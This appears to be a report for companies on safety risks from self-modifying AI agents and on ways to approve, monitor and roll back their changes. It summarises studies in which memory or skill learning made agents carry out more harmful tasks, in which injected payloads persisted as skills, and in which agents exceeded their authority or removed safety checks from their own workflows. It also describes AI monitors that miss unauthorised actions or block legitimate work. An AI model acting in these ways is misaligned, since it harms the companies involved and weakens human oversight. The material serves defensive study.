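**Workflow.** AFlow searches for the arrangement of steps that produces the best code. After 20 rounds, it had arrived at a workflow that generates three answers, then combines them or chooses one. The selection step tended to pick the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request can be the most harmful one. The share of malicious requests that succeeded was already 54.4% before AFlow changed anything, and it rose to 83.1%.

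These experiments are good early evidence that each kind of change can make an agent less safe. They don't show how often this happens in companies, and Shao and colleagues call for larger tests in realistic settings. All the models tested are from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current models.

### Later results on memory

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addressed part of the problem with the SE-Agent comparison. The researchers let agents save experience only from harmless tasks, then gave them harmful ones. The agents carried out more harmful tasks than before in all seven models and on all three benchmarks. On BrowserART, which tests agents that use a web browser, the increase ranged from 6 to 14 percentage points.

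They also tested whether longer prompts alone could explain the result. For five models, they removed the saved experience and lengthened the instructions by the same amount. The table shows the share of harmful BrowserART tasks that the agents carried out.

| Model | No experience | Saved experience | Longer instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17% | 22% | 17% |
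| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

Longer instructions alone account for little of the increase here, but they produced about a third of the rise for GPT-4o in a household simulation.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the effect to the records of completed tasks, which show how to proceed but contain few examples of stopping, and so make the model more likely to act. Retrieving more records at once made the agents less safe, although each record was harmless.

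The researchers also examined individual cases and found that, in some, the saved experience had mainly taught the agent the correct output format, which let it finish a harmful task it had previously bungled. This accounted for 18% to 39% of the cases examined in the household simulation and at most 17% on BrowserART. The agent still became more dangerous in these cases, but this explanation is less worrying because the agent had become more competent, not less cautious.

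### Later results on skills

Mao and colleagues examined whether unsafe skills cause harm in later, innocent tasks. In one of their examples, a user asks a coding agent for a setup step that sends local settings to an outside address, and has it save the step as the team's standard. Many tasks later, someone asks for the standard setup in a new project, and the agent repeats the leak.

The test kept only the library of skills between tasks, so any lasting change had to come from there. Each of 25 sequences contained nine malicious tasks and nine related harmless ones, and ended with three harmless tasks in a new session. The test covered 21 combinations of agent and learning method. All 21 wrote unsafe skills, and 15 caused harm in the new session. The second number is smaller because an unsafe skill has an effect only if the agent later retrieves and follows it.

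Learning made the agents better at harmless tasks in 15 combinations and more harmful on malicious tasks in 17. A company that measured only its agent's usefulness could easily miss the increase in harm.

Half of the tasks from which these agents learned were malicious, far more than most companies would expect. When the agents learned only from harmless tasks, the rate of harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. Zhao and colleagues found a clear effect from harmless experience, but they then tested their agents with harmful requests, while Mao and colleagues used innocent ones. For a company whose staff mostly mean well, the 1.5% is probably the more relevant result. It comes from a single underlying model, MiniMax-M2.7, and AI judges decided what counted as harm.

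It is unclear whether the damage builds up over time. Lin and colleagues assume that safety compliance falls by 1% per round of changes, and calculate that it would be about 40% lower after 50 rounds (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61). Shao and colleagues found a gradual decline when models retrained themselves and an abrupt one in the refund simulation. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, harmful behaviour rose quickly and then levelled off, though it rose again in runs of more than 800 steps. A company therefore can't rely on seeing a slow decline before something goes wrong.

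### OpenClaw and Hermes

Lin and colleagues compared OpenClaw and Hermes because they do similar work but save changes differently. Both are assistants that people run themselves and connect to services such as Slack. In OpenClaw, learning is an optional plugin, and new capabilities wait in a queue until the user approves them. In Hermes, a background process regularly reviews recent conversations and writes new skills from them.

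Lin and colleagues wrote 40 test payloads, ten each for corrupted behaviour, leaked system information, degraded service and loss of privacy. They ran each payload three times with GPT-5 as the model, on the versions current in June 2026.

| Route into the agent | Payloads stopped (of 40) |
|---|---|
| Hermes, background review | 0 |
| Hermes, ordinary installation with a security scanner | 1 |
| OpenClaw, approval queue | 40, awaiting the user's decision |

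All 40 payloads persisted in Hermes through the background review, because the scanner doesn't check skills that the agent writes itself. The scanner's one success was on the other route. Lin and colleagues' abstract mistakenly gives the scanner's 2.5% success rate as the rate for the background review. Hermes did badly on both routes. A company that saw "security scanner" in a feature list might assume it checked every new skill.

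A payload counts as "persisted" if it ended up in a saved skill, whether or not that skill later did damage. In six of Mao and colleagues' 21 combinations, the agent wrote unsafe skills but didn't carry harm into a new session. Some of the payloads weren't attacks in the ordinary sense. In one, which involved no attacker, a user mentions in confidence that work has become stressful, and Hermes saves a skill that looks for signs of emotional strain. An employer would still have good reason to worry about that skill.

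Lin and colleagues are also careless with some details. They give the number of areas in which Hermes is exposed as four in one place and seven in another, and they write in their conclusion that the scanner blocked five of eight payloads. They report that skills in Hermes never expire and that no person approves them, but Nous Research's documentation describes both archiving and optional approval. The researchers may have tested an earlier version or left the approval setting off. Archiving would remove only unused skills, so a harmful skill in regular use would stay.

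### How far the results apply to companies

The forty-out-of-forty result does not estimate how often a real attack would succeed, because Lin and colleagues chose the scenarios and delivered every payload to the agent themselves. An attacker would first have to get the payload to the agent, perhaps past an email filter. The resulting skill would then have to do something harmful within the agent's permissions. For example, a skill for exporting customer records would fail if the agent could reach only a project folder with no customer records in it.

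The results apply most directly to shadow agents. An employee who installs Hermes on a work laptop will probably keep the default settings and give it access to whatever they use themselves. Both assistants have at least 140,000 stars each on GitHub, but stars are bookmarks and don't measure how many companies run them. For commercial agents, the study mainly suggests checking whether changes the agent makes itself go through the same controls as software a person installs.

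### Whether most attack surfaces lack a defence

Lin and colleagues make a much broader claim than their case study supports. They divide the ways to attack a self-changing agent into a grid of 25 cells. Four rows cover the parts of the agent, and a fifth covers groups of agents. The five columns cover the stages of a change, from initial setup to use. They rate 17 cells as having no effective defence, seven as having insufficient defences, and one as having a partial defence.

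The paper's own results make this claim hard to accept as written. Its tables assign the 40 payloads to 18 cells, but it rates only eight cells in the whole grid as having any defence. At least ten of the 18 must therefore be rated as having "no effective defence", yet OpenClaw's approval queue stopped every payload in those cells.

Lin and colleagues could reply that the queue only postpones the problem. They didn't test whether users would reject the payloads, and a busy user might approve a skill with a sensible name and tidy documentation. An agent that needs approval for every change also doesn't meet their definition of a self-evolving agent. So there may be no known defence that lets an agent change itself unattended and stay safe. Chen and colleagues' survey gives this narrower claim some support, since they found little evidence on repairing the later effects of a bad change. But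 most companies don't need their agents to change themselves unattended.

Lin and colleagues' strongest argument is that if a safety check slows an agent down and the agent can edit its own workflow, a process that rewards speed will tend to remove the check. This can happen even if the agent has no unsafe goal. The argument doesn't apply to controls that the agent can't edit. A payment system that requires an approved invoice will refuse the subscription renewal whatever the invoice agent has saved in its memory. But such controls cover only the harms that somebody anticipated, so a mail server with no volume limit would still deliver all 40,000 emails.

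## Reviewing and reversing an agent's changes to itself

A reviewer could have caught the bulk-email skill by reading it before the agent used it a second time. In software teams, one developer proposes a change, another reads and tests it, and the team can return to the previous version if something breaks. A company can put an agent's memories, skills and workflow through the same process. However, an agent may propose far more changes than a developer does, and many of them are ordinary sentences rather than code.

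### A change procedure

1. List everything the agent can write to and later read back. This includes its memory and skills, instruction files such as CLAUDE.md, MCP configuration files, scheduled tasks and shared folders.
2. Keep permissions, approval rules, tests and logs under an account the agent can't use. An agent that can edit its own tests can pass any of them.
3. Store proposed changes in a separate place from which the harness never loads anything.
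4. Test each proposal in an isolated copy of the agent, both on tasks it should improve and on tasks the agent already does well.
5. Approve trivial changes automatically and send the rest to a person who can answer for the harm they might do.
6. Save a version of everything the agent has learned, with the reason for the change, the material the agent was reading when it wrote it, and the approver's name.
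7. Watch what the agent does with the change for a set period.
8. Return to the earlier version if results get worse or the change does something nobody approved.

Skills, like permissions, can be risky in combination, so testing each one alone isn't enough. For example, an installed skill might export customer records to a folder, and a new one might publish whatever is in that folder. Chen and colleagues describe ChainGuard, a system that traces how a new skill would connect to the installed ones and blocks it if together they would form a harmful chain.

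They also point out that evidence that a change is useful isn't permission to use it more widely. *MemSkill* (2026) describes a research system that automates the last steps of the procedure. It saves a snapshot of the skills after each round of changes, returns to the best snapshot if performance falls, and limits the number of changes per round. But Mao and colleagues found that learning often made agents both better at their work and more harmful. A rollback triggered only by a fall in performance would not undo such changes.

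### Who approves each change and what rollback restores

| What changes | Who should approve | What rollback can restore | What it can't undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Nobody for routine notes; the agent's owner for any note that relaxes a check or affects other users | The earlier notes | Payments the agent made because of a false note |
| Skills | The agent's owner, plus the security team if the skill sends data out, moves money or runs commands | The earlier skills, including any the new one displaced | Emails already sent, and files the skill created elsewhere |
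| Connectors | The owner of the connected system and the security team | The earlier version and permissions, if the supplier still offers that version | Data that has already left |
| Workflow code | The engineers responsible for it, through ordinary code review | The earlier code | Work the agent did while a check was missing |

Memory is the hardest to review because there is so much of it, and a person who has to approve 200 notes a day will stop reading them. Notes that record an event, such as "On 3 March, the manager waived the second check while the purchasing system was down", can be saved automatically, but notes that give an instruction, such as "Second check not needed", should wait for the owner's approval. The payment system should still enforce the second check, because wording alone won't prevent every mistake. Chen and colleagues report that stating a memory's source in plain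 language reduced prohibited actions in a test called AuthMem-Bench but didn't eliminate them.

Reversing a change to an agent's skills requires a snapshot of the whole skill library, because accepting one skill can remove another. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) tested a system whose ordinary version dropped its least-used skills to make room for new ones when the library was full. In a finance department, the least-used skill might be the one for closing the year's accounts, and deleting the new skill that replaced it wouldn't bring it back.

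### One skill from proposal to withdrawal

Suppose the support agent's company had followed this procedure at the time of the outage. On 4 May, the agent proposes a skill called "outage-apology". The skill looks up the affected customers, saves the list in a shared folder and sends everyone on it the same email. The harness puts the proposal in the holding area with a link to the outage ticket.

The company tests the skill with a dummy mail server, and a single request produces 6,200 messages. OpenAI recommends showing reviewers the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination. Those details matter here because the agent already has permission to send email, so a reviewer who saw only "sends email" would find nothing new.

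The head of support and the security team approve version 1 until 31 August, on two conditions. The skill may write only to customers named on an open outage ticket, and the mail server will hold any batch of more than 50 messages until a person releases it. The mail server enforces the second condition, but the first is only a line in the skill's text, so the agent might ignore it.

The skill works well twice in May. In June the agent retrieves it while answering a question about prices and tries to send 40,000 messages, but the mail server holds the batch before any go out. The owner decides to withdraw the skill. Restoring the snapshot from before 4 May would also remove eleven unrelated skills that people have approved since, so the owner deletes only this one.

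### What deletion leaves behind

The agent still has a memory that "customers appreciate proactive emails". It also has a second skill, "price-update", which it adapted from the first with its own copy of the sending steps. The shared folder still holds 6,200 customers' addresses. Deleting the first skill affects none of these, because the agent made copies rather than links. The second skill could produce the same 40,000 emails, and the memory might lead the agent to write the first skill again.

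Harmful skills can also survive the deletion of the records an agent learned them from. In *SkillJack*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) deleted those records, and the skills still worked in 80% of matched cases, though the study tested a single model and used automated judgements rather than real damage. Chen and colleagues therefore treat blocking an event, repairing its cause and repairing whatever derives from that cause as separate steps. In the example, the mail server blocked the event and the deletion repaired part of its cause.

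To find the rest, the company needs to know what was in the agent's prompt each time it saved something. It can then treat an item as a possible descendant of a skill s if s, or another possible descendant of s, was in the prompt when the agent wrote the item. This definition is too broad, because if the agent used the skill in 300 tasks and saved two notes in each, the list has at least 600 entries, and most will be harmless. The owner could first search for entries that copy the sending steps and suspend them, then let the other notes expire unless someone renews them.

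The company should then ask the agent the question about prices again, and repeat the test a few weeks after the agent resumes learning. A week without problems is weak evidence that the reversal worked, because a leftover skill has no effect until the agent gets a task that uses it.

### When a connector gains new actions

Connector updates bypass the holding area because the agent doesn't propose them. The company needs a separate list of approved actions for each connector, including each action's name, description and inputs. Whenever the harness connects, it compares the connector's current list with the approved one and passes only the matching actions to the model. If a helpdesk connector adds "issue refund", the agent can keep reading tickets but can't use the new action until the owner of the refund system approves it.

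The comparison should include tool descriptions because the model uses them to choose its tools. The owner also needs to check the new action together with the old ones, since a customer can persuade an agent that both reads customers' messages and issues refunds to give them a refund.

This check can miss changes made by a supplier that runs the connector on its own servers, because the supplier can change what an action does while keeping its name, description and inputs the same. Keeping the connector at a fixed version helps only if the company runs the software itself. A credential that only allows reading tickets is better protection, since the helpdesk system would then block a refund whatever actions the connector offered. OpenAI also recommends having an emergency way to disable a risky capability, which the company would need if it discovered such a change late.

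### How well tests identify good changes

The whole procedure relies on tests that can distinguish good changes from bad ones. In September 2026, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, examined this with agents that traded in a simulated market. (They are a different group from Lin, Deng and colleagues, who compared OpenClaw and Hermes.)

Each agent went through five trading episodes and could revise its memory or skills after each one. The researchers froze a copy after every revision and tested it on episodes the agent hadn't encountered. Some sequences of episodes repeated one kind of market, others introduced unrelated markets to test whether the agent retained what it had learned, and others reversed a rule it had learned. The benchmark has 1,800 sequences, based partly on public cryptocurrency trading data.

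In the most relevant part of the study, the agent wrote several candidate versions of its skill document at each update, and an acceptance rule either saved one or kept the current document. The researchers compared an open rule with a safeguarded one, which required an improvement on test cases and limited how many cases could get worse. They then checked every candidate on unseen episodes.

| Measure | Open rule | Safeguarded rule |
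|---|---|---|
| Harmful changes accepted | 12.4% | 6.2% |
| Improvements missed | 0% | 16.5% |
| Accepted changes that helped on unseen episodes | 9.3% | 29.5% |
| Beneficial candidates selected | 52.9% | 41.9% |
| Agreement between test cases and unseen episodes | 56.9% | 55.8% |

"Harmful" here means that the agent traded worse. Nobody attacked these agents, and the study didn't measure leaks or unauthorised actions.

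The safeguards halved the rate of harmful changes, mainly by accepting fewer changes. The last row shows that the tests didn't get any better at predicting results. The open rule's 0% overstates its performance, because it selected only about half of the beneficial candidates. The figure probably counts only improvements lost through a rejection, and the open rule rejected almost nothing.

One update shows why the choice is difficult. Candidate B did much better than before on a task where the market's rule had just changed, but worse on an earlier task. Candidate C had the best average but did badly on the new task. The safeguards rejected both. B was probably the right choice if the old rule no longer applied. The scores couldn't establish that, but a person who knew that the market had changed could have. Likewise, a manager who knows that the purchasing system is working again can make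 a judgment about an invoice agent that scores alone can't support.

A single test run can also mislead. The researchers ran one saved skill document 50 times on a familiar kind of episode, and it outperformed the non-learning agent in 43 runs. A company that tested only familiar tasks would have approved the document, but it did worse than the non-learning agent in 48 of 50 runs on an episode with altered conditions.

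### When a safeguard is worth its cost

Let H be the cost of accepting a harmful change and M the cost of missing an improvement. If both percentages are shares of all update opportunities, then for every 100 opportunities the safeguard prevents 6.2 harmful changes and loses 16.5 improvements. It pays when

6.2 · H > 16.5 · M

or when a harmful change costs more than about 2.7 times as much as a missed improvement.

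However, Lin, Liu and colleagues don't state what either percentage is a share of. Elsewhere they report that, with safeguards, the share of opportunities at which the agent saved a change fell by 60.7 percentage points. If the open rule saved a change every time, the safeguarded rule did so 39.3% of the time. If 6.2% is a share of saved changes, that is only 2.4 harmful changes per 100 opportunities, and the safeguard prevents ten harmful changes per 100 opportunities. The table gives the break-even under different readings.

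| Reading | Harmful changes prevented per 100 opportunities | Improvements lost per 100 opportunities | Break-even H/M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are shares of all opportunities | 6.2 | 16.5 | 2.7 |
| Harmful is a share of saved changes; missed is a share of all opportunities | 10.0 | 16.5 | 1.7 |
| Harmful is a share of saved changes; missed is a share of rejections | 10.0 | 10.0 | 1.0 |
| The paper's separate comparison of the two rules, if its base is all opportunities | 3.3 | 15.1 | 4.6 |

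The 2.7 figure is therefore one possible answer, and a company shouldn't base a policy on it. The study's more direct evidence for safeguards is that they improved all five of its measures of later performance, which cover familiar tasks, altered tasks, retention and adaptation to a reversed rule. In this market, the benefit of avoiding bad changes evidently outweighed the loss of some good ones.

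The calculation also leaves out the reviewer's time. If a person spends R on each proposal, the condition under the first reading becomes

6.2 · H > 16.5 · M + 100 · R

If a missed improvement is worth $10 and reviewing each proposal takes $5 of a person's time, review is worthwhile only when a harmful change would cost more than about $107. A note about how someone likes their reports formatted will never cost that much, so it isn't worth a person's review. A skill that can email every customer could easily cost more than the threshold in any row of the table.

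### Automated review

A second model could read the proposals that people have no time for. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* with EVOLVE, a system that writes guardrail tools and reuses and combines them over time. These tools are small programs that check an agent's planned actions for danger.

With DeepSeek and GPT-4o, on average over 20% of these safety tools had vulnerabilities, such as writing sensitive data to a log or allowing an attacker to inject commands, although the instructions had specifically warned the model against these flaws. EVOLVE therefore runs each new tool in a sandbox, and an auditor (a model with its own instructions) checks it for ten kinds of flaw. If the tool fails, the auditor repairs and rechecks it. After three unsuccessful rounds, the system discards the tool. For programming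 tasks with DeepSeek, this process reduced the share of vulnerable tools from 44.78% to 8.20%.

Those percentages come from a model's judgements, so a check by four outside security researchers is more informative. They examined 120 tools before repair and 120 after for each of three benchmarks, without seeing the auditor's verdicts. The table shows their combined results.

| | Before repair | After repair |
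|---|---|---|
| Tools with a flaw, according to the researchers | 86 of 360 (24%) | 26 of 360 (7%) |
| Flawed tools that the auditor had passed | 12 of 86 (14%) | 6 of 26 (23%) |

The repairs worked. If the company also discarded everything the auditor still flagged, only about 2% of the remaining tools would be flawed. But the auditor missed a larger share of the flaws that survived its own repairs. The numbers are small, and the surviving flaws may have been the subtle ones. A model that has just fixed a tool may well also be poor at finding what it left broken. Yang and colleagues call the audit independent, but the auditor uses the same underlying model as the parts of the system that write the tools.

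The audit also looks only for faults in the code. The outage-apology skill could easily have passed, since it was competently written and did what the agent intended. A reviewing model for a company's agents would also have to check who could receive the emails.

The more general objection is that a reviewer that learns is also a self-modifying agent. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests, EVOLVE's library grew from 21 tools to 84, so by the end it was using many tools that nobody had approved to judge actions. Adding a second learning reviewer to check the first wouldn't solve this, because the second would need checking too.

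A company can end this regress by not letting the reviewer learn on its own. It can require a person's approval for any change to the reviewer's model or instructions, and test each new version on a private set of changes people have already judged, including some bad ones. This makes the reviewer slower to recognise new problems, the weakness EVOLVE was meant to overcome. The company can limit the damage from the reviewer's mistakes by following OpenAI's rule that advisory checks should never be the only protection against unacceptable effects. For example, if the reviewer wrongly passes the email skill, the mail server still holds the batch.

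### The case for forbidding self-modification

A company could avoid most of this work by not letting its agents change themselves. People would still update the instructions and skills, and the agent would start each task from the same approved state.

A company might lose little by reversing an agent's changes to itself, at least where the agent gets no reliable feedback. *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026) found that when agents rewrote skills written by experts without feedback, the skills got worse round after round. The rewriting pulled each skill towards what the model would have written anyway, and the facts the model didn't already know disappeared first. In a company, these include facts such as which supplier quotes prices without tax. In the same paper, leaving the experts' text unchanged and marking the parts the model didn't already know for the agent's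 attention raised its success rate by an average of 4.8 percentage points.

The argument for banning self-modification is weaker where the agent gets good feedback. In the trading study, the best learning method improved results on both familiar and altered tasks, and most of the combinations Mao and colleagues tested became better at harmless work. A company that does ban self-modification has to enforce the ban technically as well as instruct the agent to follow it. For a coding agent, this means making the instruction files in the project folder read-only for the agent's account.

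A sensible default is to forbid self-modification for any agent that has no owner or that can pay people, change access rights or contact customers in bulk. Other agents can propose changes if someone has time to read them. If nobody does, a ban is safer than having someone approve the changes unread.

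## Approving, monitoring and stopping agents

An agent that never changes itself can still pay the wrong supplier or delete the wrong file. A company can hold actions like these at an approval gate, where a person or an automated check outside the agent allows or blocks them. It can also monitor the agent and stop it when something goes wrong. People have time to review only a small share of agents' actions, so rules and software have to handle the rest.

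### Which actions should wait

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends classifying actions by their potential impact, likelihood and how easily the company could reverse them. It wants the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval. An agent that mistakes a subscription renewal for ordinary invoice processing would probably also rate the renewal as routine.

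A company can ask whether it could undo an agent's action, whether the action involves sensitive data, and whether it affects anyone outside the company. The treatments below are suggestions.

| Action | Can the company undo it? | Sensitive data? | Outside effect? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit code on a separate branch | Yes | Rarely | No | Goes ahead |
| Read one customer's case | No | Yes | The model's provider receives the text | Goes ahead if the task needs that case |
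| Pay an approved invoice | Sometimes | Bank details | Yes | The payment system checks the invoice |
| Renew a subscription | Rarely | No | Yes | The agent's owner decides |
| Delete a production database | Only from a backup | Yes | Customers may lose service | A person decides, and deletion starts after a delay |
| Send customer records to a new address | No | Yes | Yes | Blocked unless a person approves |
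| Delete logs | Only from a copy | Often | No | Held until a person reviews the request |

The fact that an action affects someone outside the company isn't enough reason to require a person's approval, because then every routine reply to a customer would wait. A company can also reduce the number of actions waiting for approval by making actions easier to undo. If a deletion takes effect only after 48 hours, someone can cancel a mistake, so fewer deletions need approval in advance. A delay doesn't help once data has left the company.

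### How much people can review

Suppose a company has 200 agents, each taking 50 consequential actions a day. If a person needs two minutes to review each action, reviewing all 10,000 would take about 333 hours a day, or 42 people working eight hours each. Reviewing only 2% of them would take under seven hours, which one person could manage.

Preventing harm from the other 9,800 actions depends on how the 2% are chosen and on controls that work without a reviewer, such as a payment token valid for only one invoice or a mail server that holds large batches of email. If ten of the 10,000 daily actions are harmful, a random 2% sample would include one of them about every five days, while a good selection rule might send nine of them to a reviewer every day.

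The reviewer still has to notice the problem. Let H be the number of harmful actions, s the share of them that the company sends to a person, and h the share of those that the person rejects. If nothing else blocks them, the number that go ahead is

H · (1 − s · h)

If 10 actions are harmful (H = 10) and 90% of them reach a reviewer (s = 0.9), a perfect reviewer would stop nine and only the unreviewed one would go through, but real reviewers do much worse.

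### How carefully people review repeated requests

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission requests from the company's coding agent. Most requests are probably harmless, so this rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. But they reject 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that they read plans more closely than individual commands.

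Anthropic also had a research vendor give 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replace one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 13.6% blocked it. The share was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's AI reviewer, called auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers blocked only six commands that the AI reviewer had allowed, so requiring both to approve each command would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%. However, the testers weren't working on their own projects and knew they were being evaluated, so they may have taken less care than they would with their employer's systems. The result also favors a product that Anthropic sells.

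The information shown in an approval request makes a large difference. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so a reviewer who sees only the last step has no reason to object.

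They had 80 volunteers make 12 decisions each, with a different kind of approval screen for each group of 20.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact tool inputs as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original limits and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
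| The same facts, arranged to show the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Rearranging it may also have helped, but the estimated reduction of 7.9 percentage points has an interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Neither layout worked well when the violation depended on several earlier steps; reviewers approved seven of 30 unsafe requests under each.

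Half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study were unsafe, so the volunteers had good reason to stay alert. This may partly explain why they rejected 45% of unsafe requests even with the shortest description, while Anthropic's testers blocked only 13.6%. Reviewers in a company might see one harmful request a week.

In the example with ten harmful actions, about three go ahead if the reviewer rejects 75.8% of those they see, and nearly nine go ahead if the reviewer rejects 13.6%. Even if the selection rule sent all ten to the second reviewer, more than eight would go ahead. A company with inattentive reviewers would therefore gain much more by improving their screens and reducing their workload than by refining its selection rule.

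*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files in ordinary use and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval request was uninformative (some reports involved both). For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but doesn't show what the script does.

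The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. A long record of approvals may therefore reflect fatigue and is poor evidence that the company can safely remove the approval step. After one practitioner refused several requests, the agent tried another approach, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit. A refusal should apply to the outcome, such as sending a file outside the company, rather than to one command.

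A company can test whether its reviewers pay attention. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends measuring how long approvals take and how often reviewers reject or edit requests, and planting incorrect but harmless requests that the system blocks before they take effect. Twenty planted requests would be enough to distinguish a reviewer who catches 14% of errors from one who catches 76%, but not to distinguish a 70% catch rate from an 80% one.

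### What a log has to connect

A log is useful in an investigation if it connects a person's request to what happened. For the invented payment of invoice 4410, the log might contain the following.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Requester | A clerk in accounts payable |
| Agent | Invoice agent, with the identity of the running copy |
| Task | Pay invoice 4410, with a task number |
| Action | Submit a payment of $1,860 |
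| Destination | The supplier's recorded account |
| Approval | Payment system matched an approved invoice; no person involved |
| Effect | Payment completed at 14:06, with the bank's reference |

The record of the effect should come from the payment system, because the harness may record only that it sent a request. OpenAI notes that responders need to distinguish unsafe attempts that a control blocked from unauthorised effects that occurred. Every system should also record the task number, so that investigators don't have to match events by their times.

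No single source supplies all seven fields. In the table below, an access gateway is a service that checks agents' requests before passing them to other systems.

| Source | What it shows best | What it can't show | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | The user's request, the context and the tool calls | What a tool did beyond its reply | High, because prompts may contain whole customer records |
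| Access gateway | The identity, the attempted action and the decision | Requests sent by other routes, and what happened after it passed a request on | Moderate, because it shows who used which system |
| Device | Programs, files and connections on that machine | Work in a provider's cloud, and the purpose of an action | High if it also covers the employee's other activity |

The harness is the best source of information about why an agent acted, but a model's explanation doesn't reliably describe what caused its output. It is safer to use the explanation as a starting point and check it against the prompt.

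Storing full prompts creates another copy of every record an agent reads. In the earlier returns-service example, one session record would contain 340 customers' details, and a security analyst investigating an unrelated fault could read them all. OpenAI recommends keeping references and details of decisions while minimising private content. For example, a session record can often include a case number instead of the text of the case.

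But without the text, an investigator may never find the injected instruction that caused an incident. A reasonable compromise is to keep full prompts for a few weeks with restricted access, and the seven fields for longer. The Australian Signals Directorate also recommends preventing agents from writing to logs, so that a compromised agent can't alter the evidence.

### Fixed rules, anomaly detection and AI reviewers

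Fixed rules block actions that someone has defined in advance, and they can also cover data that passes through several steps. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks which files came from which data and compares the result with the user's limits. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When the researchers used it to block actions, unsafe effects fell from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent. Someone still has to state the limits, and the monitor can't follow data through tools it doesn't observe.

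Anomaly detection flags behaviour that differs from an agent's usual pattern. It would probably flag a support agent that suddenly sends 40,000 emails, but not a subscription renewal that looks like any other payment. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends anomaly detection but gives no error rates. Even a good detector could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, ten of them harmful. If the detector flags nine of the harmful actions and 1% of the 9,990 harmless ones, the company gets about 109 alerts a day, only about one in 12 of them for a harmful action.

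AI reviewers can judge actions that nobody wrote a rule for, but measurements of how well vary widely. The newsletter Resilient Cyber reports that on Anthropic's earlier benchmarks, its auto mode missed 17% of actions that went further than the user wanted. In later tests with synthetic attacks by the safety organisation Apollo Research, Anthropic reduced the miss rate from 12% to 7%.

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026; not the group that built EVOLVE) reports far higher miss rates. The researchers gave three coding agents 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files, and recorded which actions each product's AI reviewer allowed.

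| Test | Harmful or unauthorised actions missed | Legitimate actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, clearly dangerous commands | 11% | Not given |
| Anthropic, earlier benchmarks | 17% | 0.4% |
| Yang and colleagues, Claude Code | 54% | 37% |
| Yang and colleagues, Codex | 93% | 10% |
| Yang and colleagues, Qwen Code | 80% | 31% |
| Yang and colleagues, all three with stated limits | 8–26% | 2–3% |

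The tests measured different abilities. Anthropic's testers and its AI reviewer had to recognise a command that was dangerous in itself. In the other study, a user might ask an agent to delete old files for a range of tickets, and the agent would include a colleague's files. The answer key allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention this limit. Of the 143 unauthorised actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the tools' output.

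Stronger models didn't make the AI reviewers in Codex and Claude Code reliable. Codex's reviewer missed 77 of 84 unauthorised actions with its usual model and 82 with a stronger one. Claude Code's reviewer missed one of 24 instead of ten, but only because the stronger model refused to answer 197 review requests, which the product treats as blocks. With the stronger model, Claude Code also blocked 134 of 224 legitimate actions in another set of tests, up from 23.

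Stating the limits worked much better. Yang and colleagues added sentences setting limits, such as whose files the agent could delete, and both kinds of error fell. When the agents repeated the complete tasks with these limits, they proposed no unauthorised actions in 384 runs. The researchers derived the sentences from the answer key, so a company whose limits are less complete should expect a smaller improvement.

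An AI reviewer that wrongly blocks 0.4% of legitimate actions would stop about 39 out of 9,800 a day, which staff could handle. If it wrongly blocked 31%, it would stop about 3,000 a day, and staff would probably switch it off.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This advice is consistent with its testers' poor results if people receive only a few such requests and can see what each change would do. A sensible arrangement is to enforce known limits with fixed rules, have an AI reviewer check the remaining actions, and send only the most consequential ones to people.

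Some AI reviewers read an agent's work only after the agent has finished. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a system that examines completed sessions and sends suspicious ones to people. Reviewing a whole session can reveal a pattern that no single action would show, but it can't prevent the first harmful action. In October 2026, the evaluation group METR reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. OpenAI says it now monitors every reinforcement-learning training run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

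### Why teams of agents checked less

Giving each agent a colleague to check its work may not be a reliable safeguard. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that agents in teams often checked less than an agent working alone. The teams had a project manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model.

One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Meeting both goals was impossible, so the agents had to choose between them.

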